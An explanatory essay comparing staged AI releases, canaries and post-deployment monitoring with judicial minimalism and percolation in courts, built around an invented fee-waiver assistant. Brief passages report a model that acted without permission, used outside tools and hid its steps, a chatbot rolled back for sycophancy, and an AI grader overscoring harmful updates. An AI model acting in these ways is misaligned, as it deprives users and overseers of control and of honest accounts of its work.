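# Staged Deployment, Canary Releases and Monitoring of AI Systems Compared with Case-by-Case Decision in Courts

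## An unclear goal read once and applied everywhere

Staged deployment is the practice of giving a new AI model to a limited group of users first and widening access in steps, with a review after each one. Software companies have long released ordinary programs this way. AI developers also use it to learn, by watching the model in use, how it handles the minority of requests for which its goal is unclear, since they cannot write down in advance what it should do in every situation. Judges have worked with unclear instructions for far longer, but they get doubtful cases one at a time and can often see how one ruling worked out before giving the next. A model in general release, open to anyone who signs up or pays, gets all the doubtful cases at once.

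### A rule and its doubtful cases

Legal philosophers usually explain unclear rules with the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The example comes from the Oxford philosopher H.L.A. Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). Hart thought the rule clearly forbade cars, and then asked about bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. On his account, a rule has a core of clear applications and a surrounding "penumbra" of cases that the wording does not settle.

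Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor, thought that even this relied too much on the wording. His reply, *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), gives the example of a Second World War truck that local people want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, but few people would say the rule was meant for it. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) describes Fuller as insisting that a rule's language alone could never determine any legal outcome. Hart holds that some cases are doubtful, while Fuller holds that any case can become doubtful once somebody asks what the rule is for. Later writers added more examples, including the ambulance, stroller and wheelchair listed in *No Vehicles in the Park* (1999).

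Real courts face these questions too. The Institute for Justice's *No Vehicles in the Park Remix* discusses a case in which the federal appeals court in Washington had to decide whether a trailer is a vehicle under fuel-efficiency standards. Verdict's *A Supreme Court Admiralty Case Sheds Light on a Longstanding Debate* (2012) links the same kind of question to Lozman, in which the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a floating home was a "vessel".

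Pomona College's *Hart on Judicial Interpretation* asks the reader to act as a judge applying a law that fines people for using a vehicle in the park. It is already settled that cars are vehicles. Suppose the next person to contest a fine rode a bicycle. The judge hears how fast she was going, who else was on the path and what the council wanted from the rule, then upholds or cancels the fine. The ruling settles her case but leaves open how the law applies to roller skates, and probably to a child on a tricycle. Later courts may have to follow the ruling, but lawyers can still argue about which cases resemble it. If cancelling her fine leads many cyclists to race through the park, a judge can draw the line elsewhere when the next cyclist contests a fine. Some legal scholars recommend this approach, called judicial minimalism, in which judges usually rule narrowly on the case at hand and avoid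 deep theory.

### One policy for every user

A large AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers called weights. In training, a computer sets these weights by repeatedly running the model on examples, scoring the outputs and adjusting the weights slightly so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The developer then freezes the weights and copies them onto as many machines as the traffic requires. A *version* of the model is one frozen set of weights together with any standing instructions that the developer attaches to every conversation. Each version has a fixed *policy*, which is how likely it is to produce each possible output for each input.

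Two people who use the same version can get different answers, since they may have written different things and the software usually picks its words partly at random. But both answers come from the same policy. Copies of a version don't have the differences in training and recent experience that can lead two judges to disagree about bicycles.

An imaginary company will serve as the example from here on. It charges a fee for late payment, and it runs an AI assistant that handles 1,000,000 requests a day to waive that fee. The company's instruction is to waive it "in cases of genuine hardship". Many requests are easy. A customer whose house burned down last week should get the waiver, and a customer who writes that he forgot should not. Others sit in the penumbra:

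- a freelancer whose own client paid her late
- a student whose parents normally cover the bill
- a man with savings who spent the due date in hospital
- a woman asking for the third time this year, because of the same illness.

To train the assistant, the company's staff rate thousands of sample replies. Suppose that most of the samples concern lost jobs and sickness, and that the deserving customers in them usually attach a letter from an employer or a doctor. Several readings of "genuine hardship" then fit the ratings about equally well. Hardship could mean that the customer cannot cover rent and food, has a document proving a loss, or even describes distress fluently. These readings give the same answer for nearly every rated sample but different answers for the freelancer, who has no employer to write her a letter. Training will still leave the model with some way of answering her. This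 works as a reading of "genuine hardship" because it sorts people into those who pay and those who don't, even if nobody could write it down as a definition. Nobody at the company chose that reading with her case in mind.

Critics of Hart made a similar point about judges who rely on the surface of earlier decisions. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020) gives an example. If every past case involved something with four wheels that people normally use on land and that can carry a person, a judge who takes those features as the test will reach the absurd result of letting helicopters land in the park and banning wheelchairs, even though the test fits every past decision. Hart answered, in part, that the critics exaggerate how much of the law is unclear, since rules keep their core even where the edges are uncertain. His answer applies fairly well to models. Most requests for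 a waiver are probably easy, and a decent model will get them right. But if there are very many requests, even a small share of doubtful ones is a large number.

The company could write a longer instruction, such as "loss of more than a quarter of monthly income." That would help with the freelancer, but her income changes every month, so it would still be unclear which month counts. Each added definition shrinks the penumbra but creates a smaller number of new unclear cases.

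Developers of the largest models also find that their models read unclear goals in unwanted ways. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dropped the planned debut of a model named GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its conference on 29 September 2026. According to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the model strayed too often from its instructions and did not always disclose the steps it took. It also continued tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that was risky. The goal "finish the task" is unclear about how much a user would want to approve first, and the model had learned an answer in training that OpenAI did not want and, in this case, caught before release.

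### The difference in scale

*The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025) cites OpenAI's count of 2.627 billion ChatGPT messages a day in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. The current figure is almost certainly higher, since OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users and its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows that people use the service more often over time.

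Tribunals in the United Kingdom are a useful comparison because much of their work resembles the waiver example. They hear appeals, mostly against decisions by public bodies, on matters such as social security benefits, immigration, tax and special educational needs (IFS, *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?*). In the year to March 2026 they received 461,000 cases and disposed of 319,000, excluding one chamber (*Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*, 2026). At the June 2025 rate, ChatGPT received 319,000 messages in ten to eleven seconds.

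Most messages are not comparable to tribunal cases, because they ask for something like a recipe or a rewritten email and raise no doubtful question. The tribunal count also overstates the number of decisions, since it includes cases that people withdrew or that the tribunal struck out without deciding the merits. The waiver example allows a closer comparison. If one request in a hundred is doubtful, the assistant settles 10,000 doubtful cases on its first day. The whole tribunal service takes about eleven days to get through that many cases of all kinds. A tribunal would also take the doubtful cases one at a time, and slowly. Social security cases that ended in the first three months of 2026 were 35 weeks old on average.

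Tribunals do sometimes decide cases in bulk. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* attributes the year's rise in completed tax appeals mainly to "lead cases", whose outcome also settled the appeals waiting behind them. Those appeals already share the lead case's issues of law and fact, and the tribunal decides the lead case before it disposes of the others. The assistant, by contrast, answers the first freelancer and the thousandth from the same policy without a lead case, and it may give the thousandth answer before any person has looked at the first.

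If human clerks did the assistant's job and four in ten would refuse a typical freelancer, about 400 of 1,000 applicants in a day would be refused and 600 accepted. That would be unfair, but people could notice the inconsistency, because customers compare notes and a supervisor sees similar files with opposite results. A single policy that leans firmly towards refusal turns down nearly all 1,000. This treats similar cases alike, which is a real advantage over the clerks, but identical refusals give no sign of a mistake. If the goal has been misread, the error affects everyone in the same direction, and the company has to find out about it some other way.

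### Releasing in steps

Staged release practices are the developer's main way to find out early that an unclear goal has been misread. They differ in who gets the new version and in how much its answers count.

In *shadow deployment*, the new version runs on live requests, but its answers are only logged. Staff could go on deciding waivers as before and compare their decisions with the log at the end of the week. In a *canary release*, the new version's answers take effect for a small share of requests. The company might send it 1% of requests, or 10,000 a day, and compare the results with the old version's before sending more. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground to warn them of gas.

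*Gated access* limits a release to chosen or vetted users, often under contract. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that the company's strongest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, would go first to selected cybersecurity experts, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. A *usage cap* keeps access open but limits how much people may use the system, for how long, or for what. The waiver company could let the assistant decide only on fees under £20 and pass the rest to staff.

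*Post-deployment monitoring* means collecting and reviewing evidence of how a system behaves in use and what effects it has. It has to track the number of people reached as well as the rate of harm. Using simplifying assumptions, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that for one class of ChatGPT conversation, harm per exposure fell by nearly half while exposure roughly tripled, so total harm grew.

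A *rollback* withdraws a version and restores the previous one. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) gives the reason as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. A rollback changes which version later users get, but in the waiver example it would not refund anyone who had already paid a fee.

Monitoring is also subject to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: once people use a measure as a target, it stops tracking what it measured. The company cannot observe genuine hardship directly, so it might count complaints, assuming that customers complain when the assistant wrongly refuses them. The count is a *proxy metric*, a measurable quantity that people watch in place of the outcome that matters. It may be a fair guide until the company makes it a target, for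 example by training the next version to reduce complaints or by letting a team widen access only when the count is low. The easiest way to lower the count is then to waive the fee for customers who complain readily. Complaints fall, but customers in real difficulty who accept a refusal in silence still pay.

Together, these practices let a developer see some results of an interpretation before it reaches everyone, and change it if the results are bad. A tribunal ruling on one freelancer has a named person in front of it, the facts of her case, and time before the next freelancer arrives, while the company with a 1% canary has 10,000 requests a day, a set of measures and a date for the next review. Does staged release give the developer the equivalent of what the tribunal has?

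## What deciding one case at a time gives a court

The judge in the bicycle case could cancel one fine, see what happened on the park's paths and rule differently in the next cyclist's case. Legal scholars disagree about how much a court gains by working this way. The best-known defence is *One Case at a Time* (1999), in which the American law professor Cass Sunstein argued that the US Supreme Court of the 1990s mostly practised judicial minimalism and was mostly right to do so.

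### Narrow and shallow rulings

"A minimalist court settles the case before it, but it leaves many things undecided," Sunstein wrote, in a passage that *A Theory in Search of a Court, and Itself* (Siegel, 2005) quotes before criticising the theory. Minimalist rulings are narrow, in that they decide the dispute at hand, whereas a wide ruling sets a rule for a class of future disputes. They are also shallow, which Sunstein means as praise. A shallow ruling rests on reasons that people with different basic beliefs can accept, while a deep one rests on a theory of the law's ultimate purpose. Suppose three judges want to cancel the cyclist's fine. One thinks the park rule exists to prevent injuries, another thinks it protects quiet, and the third thinks courts should read any penalty in favour of the accused. They can agree that a woman riding slowly along an empty path owes nothing, and leave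 their theories out of the judgment.

A ruling can be both narrow and deep. *The Jurisprudence of Uncertainty* (Bybee, 2001), a review of the book, repeats Sunstein's example of a law against sexually explicit speech on the internet. A court might rule narrowly by striking the law down as too vague and leaving open how much protection such speech deserves online. The ruling would also be deep if the judges supported the finding of vagueness with an ambitious account of what the rule of law requires everywhere. Sunstein concludes that decisions are minimalist only "along certain dimensions".

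Minimalism differs from judicial restraint, the view that judges should leave the choices of elected bodies standing in all but the clearest cases. Devins (1999), in *The Democracy-Forcing Constitution*, cautions that Sunstein does not defend restraint. Minimalist judges strike down some laws, because always siding with the legislature would be a very wide rule. Sunstein thinks that affirmative action programmes, which weigh race to admit or hire more people from disadvantaged groups, are constitutional, yet he commends the Court for striking down a few. He thinks the mixed results keep the public arguing about the question. Devins finds this odd, since it seems to put public debate ahead of deciding the case correctly.

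Marquette University's *Minimalism and Its Limits* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the theory starts from a presumption of deference to the political branches. The disagreement is partly about what "minimalism" means. *Judicial Minimalism in the Lower Courts* separates three things called minimalism: deciding on narrow and shallow grounds, using procedural techniques to avoid deciding at all, and "Thayerian" minimalism. The last is named after James Bradley Thayer, a nineteenth-century scholar who wanted judges to strike down statutes only when the conflict with the constitution was beyond reasonable doubt. Deciding on narrow grounds is what matters for a comparison with AI releases, because it limits how many people one judgment binds.

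### Decision costs and error costs

Sunstein weighs two kinds of cost in his practical defense of narrow rulings. Decision costs are the time, effort and argument that go into reaching a ruling. Error costs are the harm that wrong rulings do.

The argument starts from a divided court facing a contested question with poor information. Its members would need a long time to agree on a general rule. Any rule they did agree on would have a fair chance of being wrong, and a wrong rule does damage in every case it covers until somebody overturns it. A narrow ruling requires the judges to agree on less. If it is wrong, it harms fewer people, and the court can learn from the result before it rules again. Devins quotes Sunstein's claim that narrow and shallow decisions make errors "less frequent and (above all) less damaging", and cites the Lochner era as an example of what can happen otherwise. Between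 1905 and 1937 the Supreme Court read free-market economics into the Constitution and struck down roughly two hundred social and economic laws. The Depression then discredited the economics, and the Court retreated under public attack.

Invented figures show how time spent deciding trades off against wrong decisions. Suppose that the company with the late-payment fee sets up an appeal panel, and that 1,000 freelancers will appeal because their own clients paid them late. The panel could rule widely on the first appeal, holding after 60 hours of argument that a client's late payment never counts as hardship. If there is a 30% chance that this is wrong, and a wrong holding makes all 1,000 pay a fee they should not owe, the expected number of wrongful fees is 300. Or the panel could rule narrowly on each appeal, at three hours an appeal, for 3,000 hours in total. Suppose it has the same 30%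 chance of starting out wrong, but would notice and correct the mistake by the twentieth appeal. Then the expected number of wrongful fees is six. Ruling narrowly takes 2,940 more hours and prevents 294 wrongful fees, or ten extra hours for each fee prevented.

Narrow rulings are worth the time they take when each error is serious, or when the court would learn quickly and so save many people from the same mistake. Preventing one wrongful deportation would be worth ten hours of a panel's time, but sparing one customer a £20 fee would not.

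Sunstein (2008), in *Beyond Judicial Minimalism*, accepts limits of this kind. Small steps sometimes increase the total work of deciding, because judges keep reopening a question that one rule could have closed. They can also produce large errors when they leave decisions to people who are likely to get them wrong. In the example, the company's staff have to guess what the panel would do with each new freelancer. A narrow ruling gives them little to go on, so the panel's caution leads to bad guesses that never appear in its records. Customers also cannot predict whether an appeal is worth making.

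The 1999 book allowed for wide rulings where people need to plan ahead, where continued uncertainty is harmful, or where the judges are confident that they are right. Bybee objects that these exceptions give judges little help. In a hard case the parties disagree about which matters are settled, so a judge has to answer much of the disputed question before knowing whether to rule narrowly. The objection is strong in constitutional law but weaker where somebody can estimate the number of people affected and the harm per error, as a company waiving fees often can.

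### How a court learns of its mistakes

Narrow rulings reduce the harm from a court's errors only if the court finds out about them. Courts can find out in several ways, and an appeal by one refused freelancer would involve most of them.

The freelancer brings a concrete dispute, with a fee, a due date and a bank statement. The US Constitution allows federal courts to decide only actual "cases" or "controversies". *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (Schauer, 2006) cites the Supreme Court's explanation that a concrete set of facts helps judges to appreciate what their rulings will do, though the paper goes on to attack this idea. The freelancer also bears the loss if the company was wrong, so she has a reason to complain and nobody has to go looking for the harm. Schauer cites the economist Steven Shavell's point that appeal courts sometimes learn only from disappointed litigants that a rule needs attention.

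The company then answers her. It has a reason to mention the savings account she left out, and she has a reason to explain that the money is for her tax bill. The judge then gives written reasons, so the losing side can see what to challenge and the next judge can see how broadly the ruling applies. Some time passes before a similar case arrives. The losing side can also appeal to other judges, who can reverse the decision.

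In a system with many courts, different judges can try different answers before one answer binds them all. American lawyers call this percolation. A federal district judge's opinion does not bind even the other judges in the same district, as the Supreme Court noted in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025). A federal appeals court binds the lower courts in its own region, and a conflict between two appeals courts is a recognised reason for the Supreme Court to take a case. By then the justices can read several sets of reasons. Sometimes they can also compare results in regions with different rules, much as a company compares a canary release with the old version. However, nobody assigned the regions at random, and the different rules may have been in force for years.

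### When one court's ruling covers the whole country

*Trump v. CASA* was about whether a single judge may cut this process short. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop recognising the citizenship of children born in the United States if their mother was in the country unlawfully or temporarily and their father was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. The order relied on a reading of an unclear phrase in the Fourteenth Amendment, which gives citizenship to people born in the country and "subject to the jurisdiction thereof". Three district courts found the order probably unlawful, and each issued a *universal injunction*, which barred officials from applying the order to anyone, including families who had not sued.

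On 27 June 2025 the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to cut the injunctions back to what the plaintiffs needed. Congress had given federal courts the kinds of remedy that English and early American courts used, and the majority found nothing like a universal injunction among them. The majority compared the proper remedy to one in a lawsuit over loud music. An order to turn the music off helps the whole street, but only the neighbour who sued can enforce it. If the noise starts again, any other neighbour would have to bring her own case.

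The majority called the policy arguments "beside the point" but set them out, and several concern how courts learn. Solicitor General D. John Sauer told the justices that universal injunctions "prevent the percolation of novel and difficult legal questions", according to The Daily Signal. He counted 40 such injunctions against the federal government, 35 of them from the same five judicial districts. The government argued that plaintiffs could pick a friendly court and needed to win only once, while it had to win everywhere. It also complained that the resulting emergency appeals forced judges to settle hard questions quickly, without full briefing.

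The challengers replied that not everyone can get to court in time, that a plainly unlawful policy should not bind one family and spare the family next door, and that thousands of separate suits waste effort. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that "No right is safe in the new legal regime the Court creates" (quoted by the American immigration lawyers' association, AILA, 2025). The law professor Sohoni calls the decision's methodology and conclusions "myopic and wrong" in *Trump v. CASA and the future of the universal injunction*.

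Both the president's order and the injunctions against it applied to the whole country at once. The order applied one reading of an unclear phrase to every birth, much as a model version applies one reading of "genuine hardship" to every request. The injunctions worked more like a rollback, since they restored the previous practice for everyone. Limiting them to the plaintiffs lets more courts consider the question. This percolation protects people from one judge's mistake, but while it continues, the government may apply its own reading, even a mistaken one, to anyone who has not sued.

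In this instance it did not last long. *CASA* did not rule out class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many. Class actions have stricter entry requirements, and a defeat binds the whole class, so its members cannot try again before another judge. Thirteen days after the decision, a federal judge in New Hampshire issued a preliminary injunction for a class. The question was urgent enough that the Supreme Court took that case before the regional appeals court had ruled on it, and on 30 June 2026 the Court held that the children are citizens at birth.

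### Missing guidance, odd cases and long delays

Siegel doubts that the Supreme Court is, or should be, as minimalist as Sunstein says. He argues that minimalism multiplies decision and error costs when other people depend on the Court for guidance. Questions that the justices leave undecided also tend to go to other courts rather than to the democratic debate that Sunstein hopes for. The Court's workload supports Siegel. In the term beginning October 2003, which he examines, the Court gave full opinions in 83 of the 7,781 cases presented to it, by Schauer's count. A question that it leaves open may stay open for years while lower-court judges, officials and lawyers guess at the answer.

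A minimalist can reply that percolation consists of these guesses, and that a wide ruling would replace many small guesses with one large guess made with less information. This reply works only if courts later review the small guesses. If an official wrongly refuses somebody a benefit and that person gives up, no court will hear about the error. Sunstein conceded this sort of burden in 2008.

Schauer's deeper objection is that the case in front of a judge may be a poor one to learn from. A judge who makes a rule has to imagine all the disputes it will cover. Psychologists have found that people judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind, which is called the availability heuristic. The judge has one vivid example in the courtroom and has to do justice to it that day, so she is likely to treat it as typical.

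Schauer gives *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) as an example of a case whose facts shaped the rule the court wrote. An Alabama official had sued over criticism connected with the civil rights movement, and a local jury had punished the newspaper. The Supreme Court, which had almost no experience of defamation cases, responded with the "actual malice" rule, under which a public official can win only by proving that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. No other country adopted that rule in the following forty years. Schauer says the justices would almost certainly have written a different rule without those facts, though he does not say the rule was wrong. In *Kumho Tire* (1999), the Court had to decide which expert witnesses a jury may hear. The expert blamed the manufacturer for the failure of a tyre that its owner had driven bald and repaired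 badly several times. The justices wrote a rule suited to bogus experts without any serious data on how common they were.

People's decisions about whether to sue make the cases a court sees less representative. If a rule gives the right answer 99% of the time, the cases that reach a court may come mainly from the other 1%, and judges will think the rule much worse than it is. Courts can also miss mistakes, because when an earlier decision has made the law clear but wrong, the side that expects to lose has little reason to go to trial.

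Sherwin (2006), in *Judges as Rulemakers*, agrees with much of this but thinks Schauer underrates two old habits that lead judges to consider more cases. Judges who follow precedent have to read earlier decisions, and judges who reason by analogy have to compare the facts of other disputes with their own. Neither author has data on how far these habits correct the bias, and Schauer admits that his examples may be unrepresentative. He also grants that legislatures have the same weakness, as when the murder of a seven-year-old girl led to Megan's Law on notifying communities about sex offenders. Schauer and Zeckhauser, in *The Trouble with Cases*, likewise find that regulators who make rules in advance often do so after notorious and untypical events.

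Deciding one case at a time seems to affect the kind of rule a court makes. Rachlinski (2006) observes that state legislatures have often put a fixed cap on damages for injuries and that no court has ever done so. Judges who see one injured person at a time may find a single figure for everyone harder to defend than legislators looking at insurance premiums do.

As a remedy, Schauer and Sherwin both suggest that a court decide the first cases narrowly and postpone the general rule until it has seen more of them. If the appeal panel ruled narrowly on the first 50 freelancers, at three hours each, and then spent 60 hours on a rule for the rest, it would use 210 hours. If it also noticed any early mistake by the twentieth appeal and then wrote a sound rule, it would still expect only about six wrongful fees. Compared with a wide ruling at the start, each wrongful fee avoided would take about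 half an hour of extra work instead of ten hours.

A staged release follows the same sequence. It has one advantage over the court, because even a small canary supplies thousands of requests a day, including easy ones that nobody would litigate. But none of those requests comes with testimony from the person affected, such as a freelancer telling the panel what the refusal did to her.

Both sequences depend on somebody noticing the mistake early, and courts can take decades to correct one. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896) the Supreme Court upheld a Louisiana law that required separate railway carriages for Black and white passengers. It did not reject segregation in public schools until *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954, 58 years later.

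Defenders of case-by-case decision can point out that narrow rulings prepared the way for *Brown*. Lawyers for the civil rights organisation NAACP won cases about law schools and graduate study in 1938 and 1950 before they asked the Court to reject segregated schooling altogether. Sunstein approves of *Brown* and holds that courts should issue wide rulings only once thought and experience justify them. This explains the years from 1938 to 1954 fairly well but does little to explain the forty-two years between *Plessy* and the 1938 case. Justice John Marshall Harlan had dissented in *Plessy* itself, and Black Americans knew what segregation did to them. The Court had enough information, but most of the people who could reverse the decision were unwilling to do so.

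The Court hesitated again soon after *Brown*. In *Naim v. Naim*, which Siegel mentions, it declined to rule on Virginia's ban on interracial marriage, although the ban was obviously unconstitutional. It did not strike down such bans until 1967. Devins would let the Court postpone most basic questions, but not forever.

### Small steps outside the courts

Government officials also work in small steps, and political scientists defended this approach, known as incrementalism, long before Sunstein wrote about judges. Its classic statement is Charles Lindblom's 1959 article on "muddling through", which Bybee summarises. Officials cannot follow the theoretical ideal of ranking their goals and comparing every way of reaching them, because people disagree about the goals and nobody has the information. So they look at a few options that differ slightly from current policy, pick one that enough people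 can accept, and return to the problem later.

The philosopher Karl Popper had already argued for piecemeal reform in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), more as a way to learn than as a way to reach agreement. A government that changes one institution at a time can compare the result with what it expected and correct any mistakes. If it redesigns a whole society at once and the result is bad, it will struggle to tell which change caused the problem.

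Bybee sets out the usual complaint against judicial incrementalism. If rulings come out of whatever compromise is available, they do not follow from known principles, so lawyers cannot predict them and little stops judges from acting on their own preferences. Twenty years after he first defended incrementalism, Lindblom wrote that people need "strategies for skillful incompleteness" because nobody can completely analyse a complex problem. That is a good answer to critics who want a full analysis before anyone acts, but a weaker one to the complaint about unpredictability, and it doesn't show that a series of small steps will lead to a good result.

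Writers on technology have said more about when trial and error will work. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem with correcting a technology along the way. At first it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, people have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse were more hopeful in *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), a study of how American regulators dealt with hazards such as toxic chemicals and nuclear power. They thought trial and error could work even for these hazards if regulators first protected people against the worst outcomes and then tested for mistakes instead of waiting for an accident to reveal them.

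Taken together, these arguments suggest that learning by small steps depends on four conditions:

- The errors are ones that people can bear, since some failures allow no second try.
- Feedback arrives before the mistake has reached many more people.
- Those who know about the harm have a reason to report it.
- Somebody has the power to reverse the step and is willing to use it.

An ordinary dispute over money in a working court system meets most of these conditions. The segregation cases met only the third. Many people reported the harm, but it was severe, it affected new people every year, and the justices left it in place for decades.

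### The case for staged release

AI developers who release systems in stages say they learn from use in much the same way. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), the company said it wanted to deploy successively more powerful systems and gain experience of running them, because it thought a gradual transition to very capable AI was better than a sudden one. On this view, laboratory tests cannot show everything people will do with a model, so a developer has to learn some of it from real use, preferably while the systems are still weak enough for mistakes to be tolerable.

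*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) makes a related argument about safety practices. Nuclear regulators can quantify the risk of damage to a reactor core, and drug regulators can require trials that measure defined effects on health. AI has no comparable body of evidence. For example, there are no past incidents from which to estimate how much a future model might help someone make a biological weapon. Waiting for methods as mature as those of the nuclear industry could take decades.

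Karnofsky therefore wants companies to publish early, imperfect "if-then" commitments and keep revising them. In such a commitment, a company promises certain safeguards if its models are found to have certain dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind, for instance, described its first Frontier Safety Framework in 2024 as exploratory. Karnofsky suggests that critics focus less on the lack of rigour in these documents and more on how often companies revise them and whether they ever settle the open questions. He also concedes a serious difficulty, which is that firm evidence about some dangers may not exist until the systems that pose them have been built.

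His argument applies only partly to releasing models. A company can easily revise a written commitment, and if the first draft was poor, the harm comes only from what the company did while relying on it. A model affects people from its first day in use, so a poor first version will have given some of them wrong answers before a better one is ready.

When staged release is compared with the courts, the argument for it is that a developer can discover a misread goal among a few users and correct it before the misreading reaches everyone. This can happen only if five premises are true.

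1. The trial is large enough to bring out the errors that matter. A court can act on one well-argued complaint, but a developer comparing two versions may need many examples of a rare mistake before it stands out.
2. Early users resemble later ones. If the first customers to get the fee assistant are salaried and comfortable with computers, their requests may contain few freelancers.
3. The signals that the developer watches show the harm. The freelancer's appeal is about the wrongful fee itself, while the company may be watching complaints or customer ratings.
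4. Correction comes in time and undoes the damage. An appeal court can order a refund, which a rollback does not provide.
5. Someone able to refuse reviews the evidence, and the lesson binds the next release. Appeal judges can overturn a ruling they did not make, and precedent carries their reasons into later cases. A company has to create both arrangements for itself.

A staged release catches and corrects a misreading only if all five conditions hold for it. If each condition held for four misreadings in five, independently of the others, a staged release would correct about a third of them. In practice the conditions are probably linked, since a company that gives a reviewer real power to stop a release is also more likely to pay for a larger trial and better measures.

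## How a staged release is run

Suppose the company with the late-payment fee already uses one version of its waiver assistant and has trained a second that it hopes will judge hardship better. It could release the second version in six steps, reaching nearly every customer after a little over five weeks. The lengths, shares and limits in the table are invented, but most of the steps are standard. AWS's *Continuous deployment*, a checklist for Amazon's cloud customers, also includes offline tests, a shadow run, a canary and a prepared way to return to the old version.

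| Step | Control | Length | Who may stop it | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | The old version, on 5,000 past requests that staff have already decided | 2 days | The engineer running the tests | More wrong refusals than the old version |
| Shadow run | The old version's answers to the same live requests | 1 week | The staff who review waivers | Reviewers usually prefer the old version's answer where the two differ |
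| 1% canary | A random 1% of customers on a fresh copy of the old version | 1 week | The engineer on duty, or an automatic alarm | Crashes, or a clear rise in complaints |
| 5% | All customers still on the old version | 1 week | Also the head of complaints | Also a rise in successful appeals |
| 25% | All customers still on the old version | 2 weeks | Also a manager from outside the team | Also any large group of customers doing clearly worse |
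| Everyone else | A random 5% of customers who stay on the old version | 2 months | The same people | Any of the above |

In the first two steps, stopping the new version means rejecting it. From the canary onwards it means a rollback.

### What each step adds

Offline tests run on stored requests, so a mistake affects no customers. They are good at catching errors that somebody thought to look for. But if staff collected the 5,000 requests in the same way as the training samples, mostly from people who had lost a job or fallen ill, the tests will show little about requests from freelancers.

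Marking errors can also let harmful updates through. Developers often use a second AI model to mark the answers, because people are slow and expensive, but that model may score them too high. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, simulated campaigns of ten proposed updates each, about half of them harmful. When the marker scored updates far too high, a test that used its scores unchecked let through at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns. A test that first measured the marker's error against a more reliable reference let no harmful updates through, though with the smallest samples it also rejected about a third of the good ones. The simulation used random numbers and no real AI system, so these rates hold only under its assumptions.

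In the shadow run, the new version receives real requests in their usual mix and volume. If its answers differ from the old version's on one request in 200, the log gains 5,000 differences a day, and staff can read a random hundred of them. They have to judge whether each one is an improvement or a mistake, since the company trained the new version to change some answers.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) measured what shadow runs add to isolated tests for upgrades to a simulated robot's software. Isolated tests caught 60% of the problems found before an upgrade was switched on, and shadow runs caught the other 40%. The isolated tests missed every case in which the robot kept retrying an action, because that fault appeared only under live timing.

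A shadow run cannot show how people would react to the new version. If the new version would refuse a freelancer, she still gets the old version's answer, so she never complains about the refusal or explains herself in a second message. With a chatbot, the log is of little use after the first reply, because the user is responding to what the old version said.

The 1% canary produces the first refusals that people receive, and it needs a control group that faces the same conditions. Requests for waivers probably rise at the end of the month, and anyone who compared this week's canary with last week's old version would blame the new version for the rise. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, describe a common solution, which their employer Netflix also uses. The software assigns users at random to the new version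 or to a fresh copy of the old one. A fresh copy makes the comparison fairer because programs often run slowly just after they start. The company should also assign customers rather than single requests, because otherwise a customer who is refused could ask again and reach the other version.

The 5% and 25% steps reach more customers and take more time. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, describe how LinkedIn runs such steps. They recommend at least a full week at the main measurement step, because a single day of data over-represents heavy users and people's reactions to a new design often fade.

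Larger shares also make the comparison more precise. If everyone outside the trial serves as the control group, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to 1/[q(1 − q)], where q is the share of users on the new version. The margin of error is therefore about five times as wide at 1% as at 50%, but only 15% wider at 25%. LinkedIn uses the small shares to protect against disasters and measures at 50%. The waiver company loses little precision by measuring at 25%.

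After the last step, the company has no control group unless it keeps some customers on the old version. LinkedIn teams sometimes do this with about 5% of users for more than a month. Xu and colleagues report that most of these teams eventually end the test without having learned anything, so they recommend it only for answering a definite question. One such question would be whether refused customers fall further behind with their bills over the following months.

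Lonkar adds that every canary needs a stated stopping condition and someone with the authority to stop it. At LinkedIn, the engineers who keep the site running approve the plan and its risk level before the first step.

### Checking the results every day

The engineer on duty will want to check the complaints every morning and roll back as soon as they look bad. That is sensible, but it makes the usual statistical test raise too many false alarms. If there is no real difference between the versions, a test at the 5% threshold has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when the data are checked once. With seven daily checks of the growing total, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 17%, and with thirty it is about 28%.

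*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports a simulation in which the false-alarm rate reached 37.6% after 100 looks at the data. In theory, the rate keeps rising with more looks. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) points out that a person who can collect unlimited data and stops at the first result under the threshold will eventually get a false alarm. Lindon and colleagues say Netflix invested in a different kind of test because its developers kept repeating tests that were valid only when run once.

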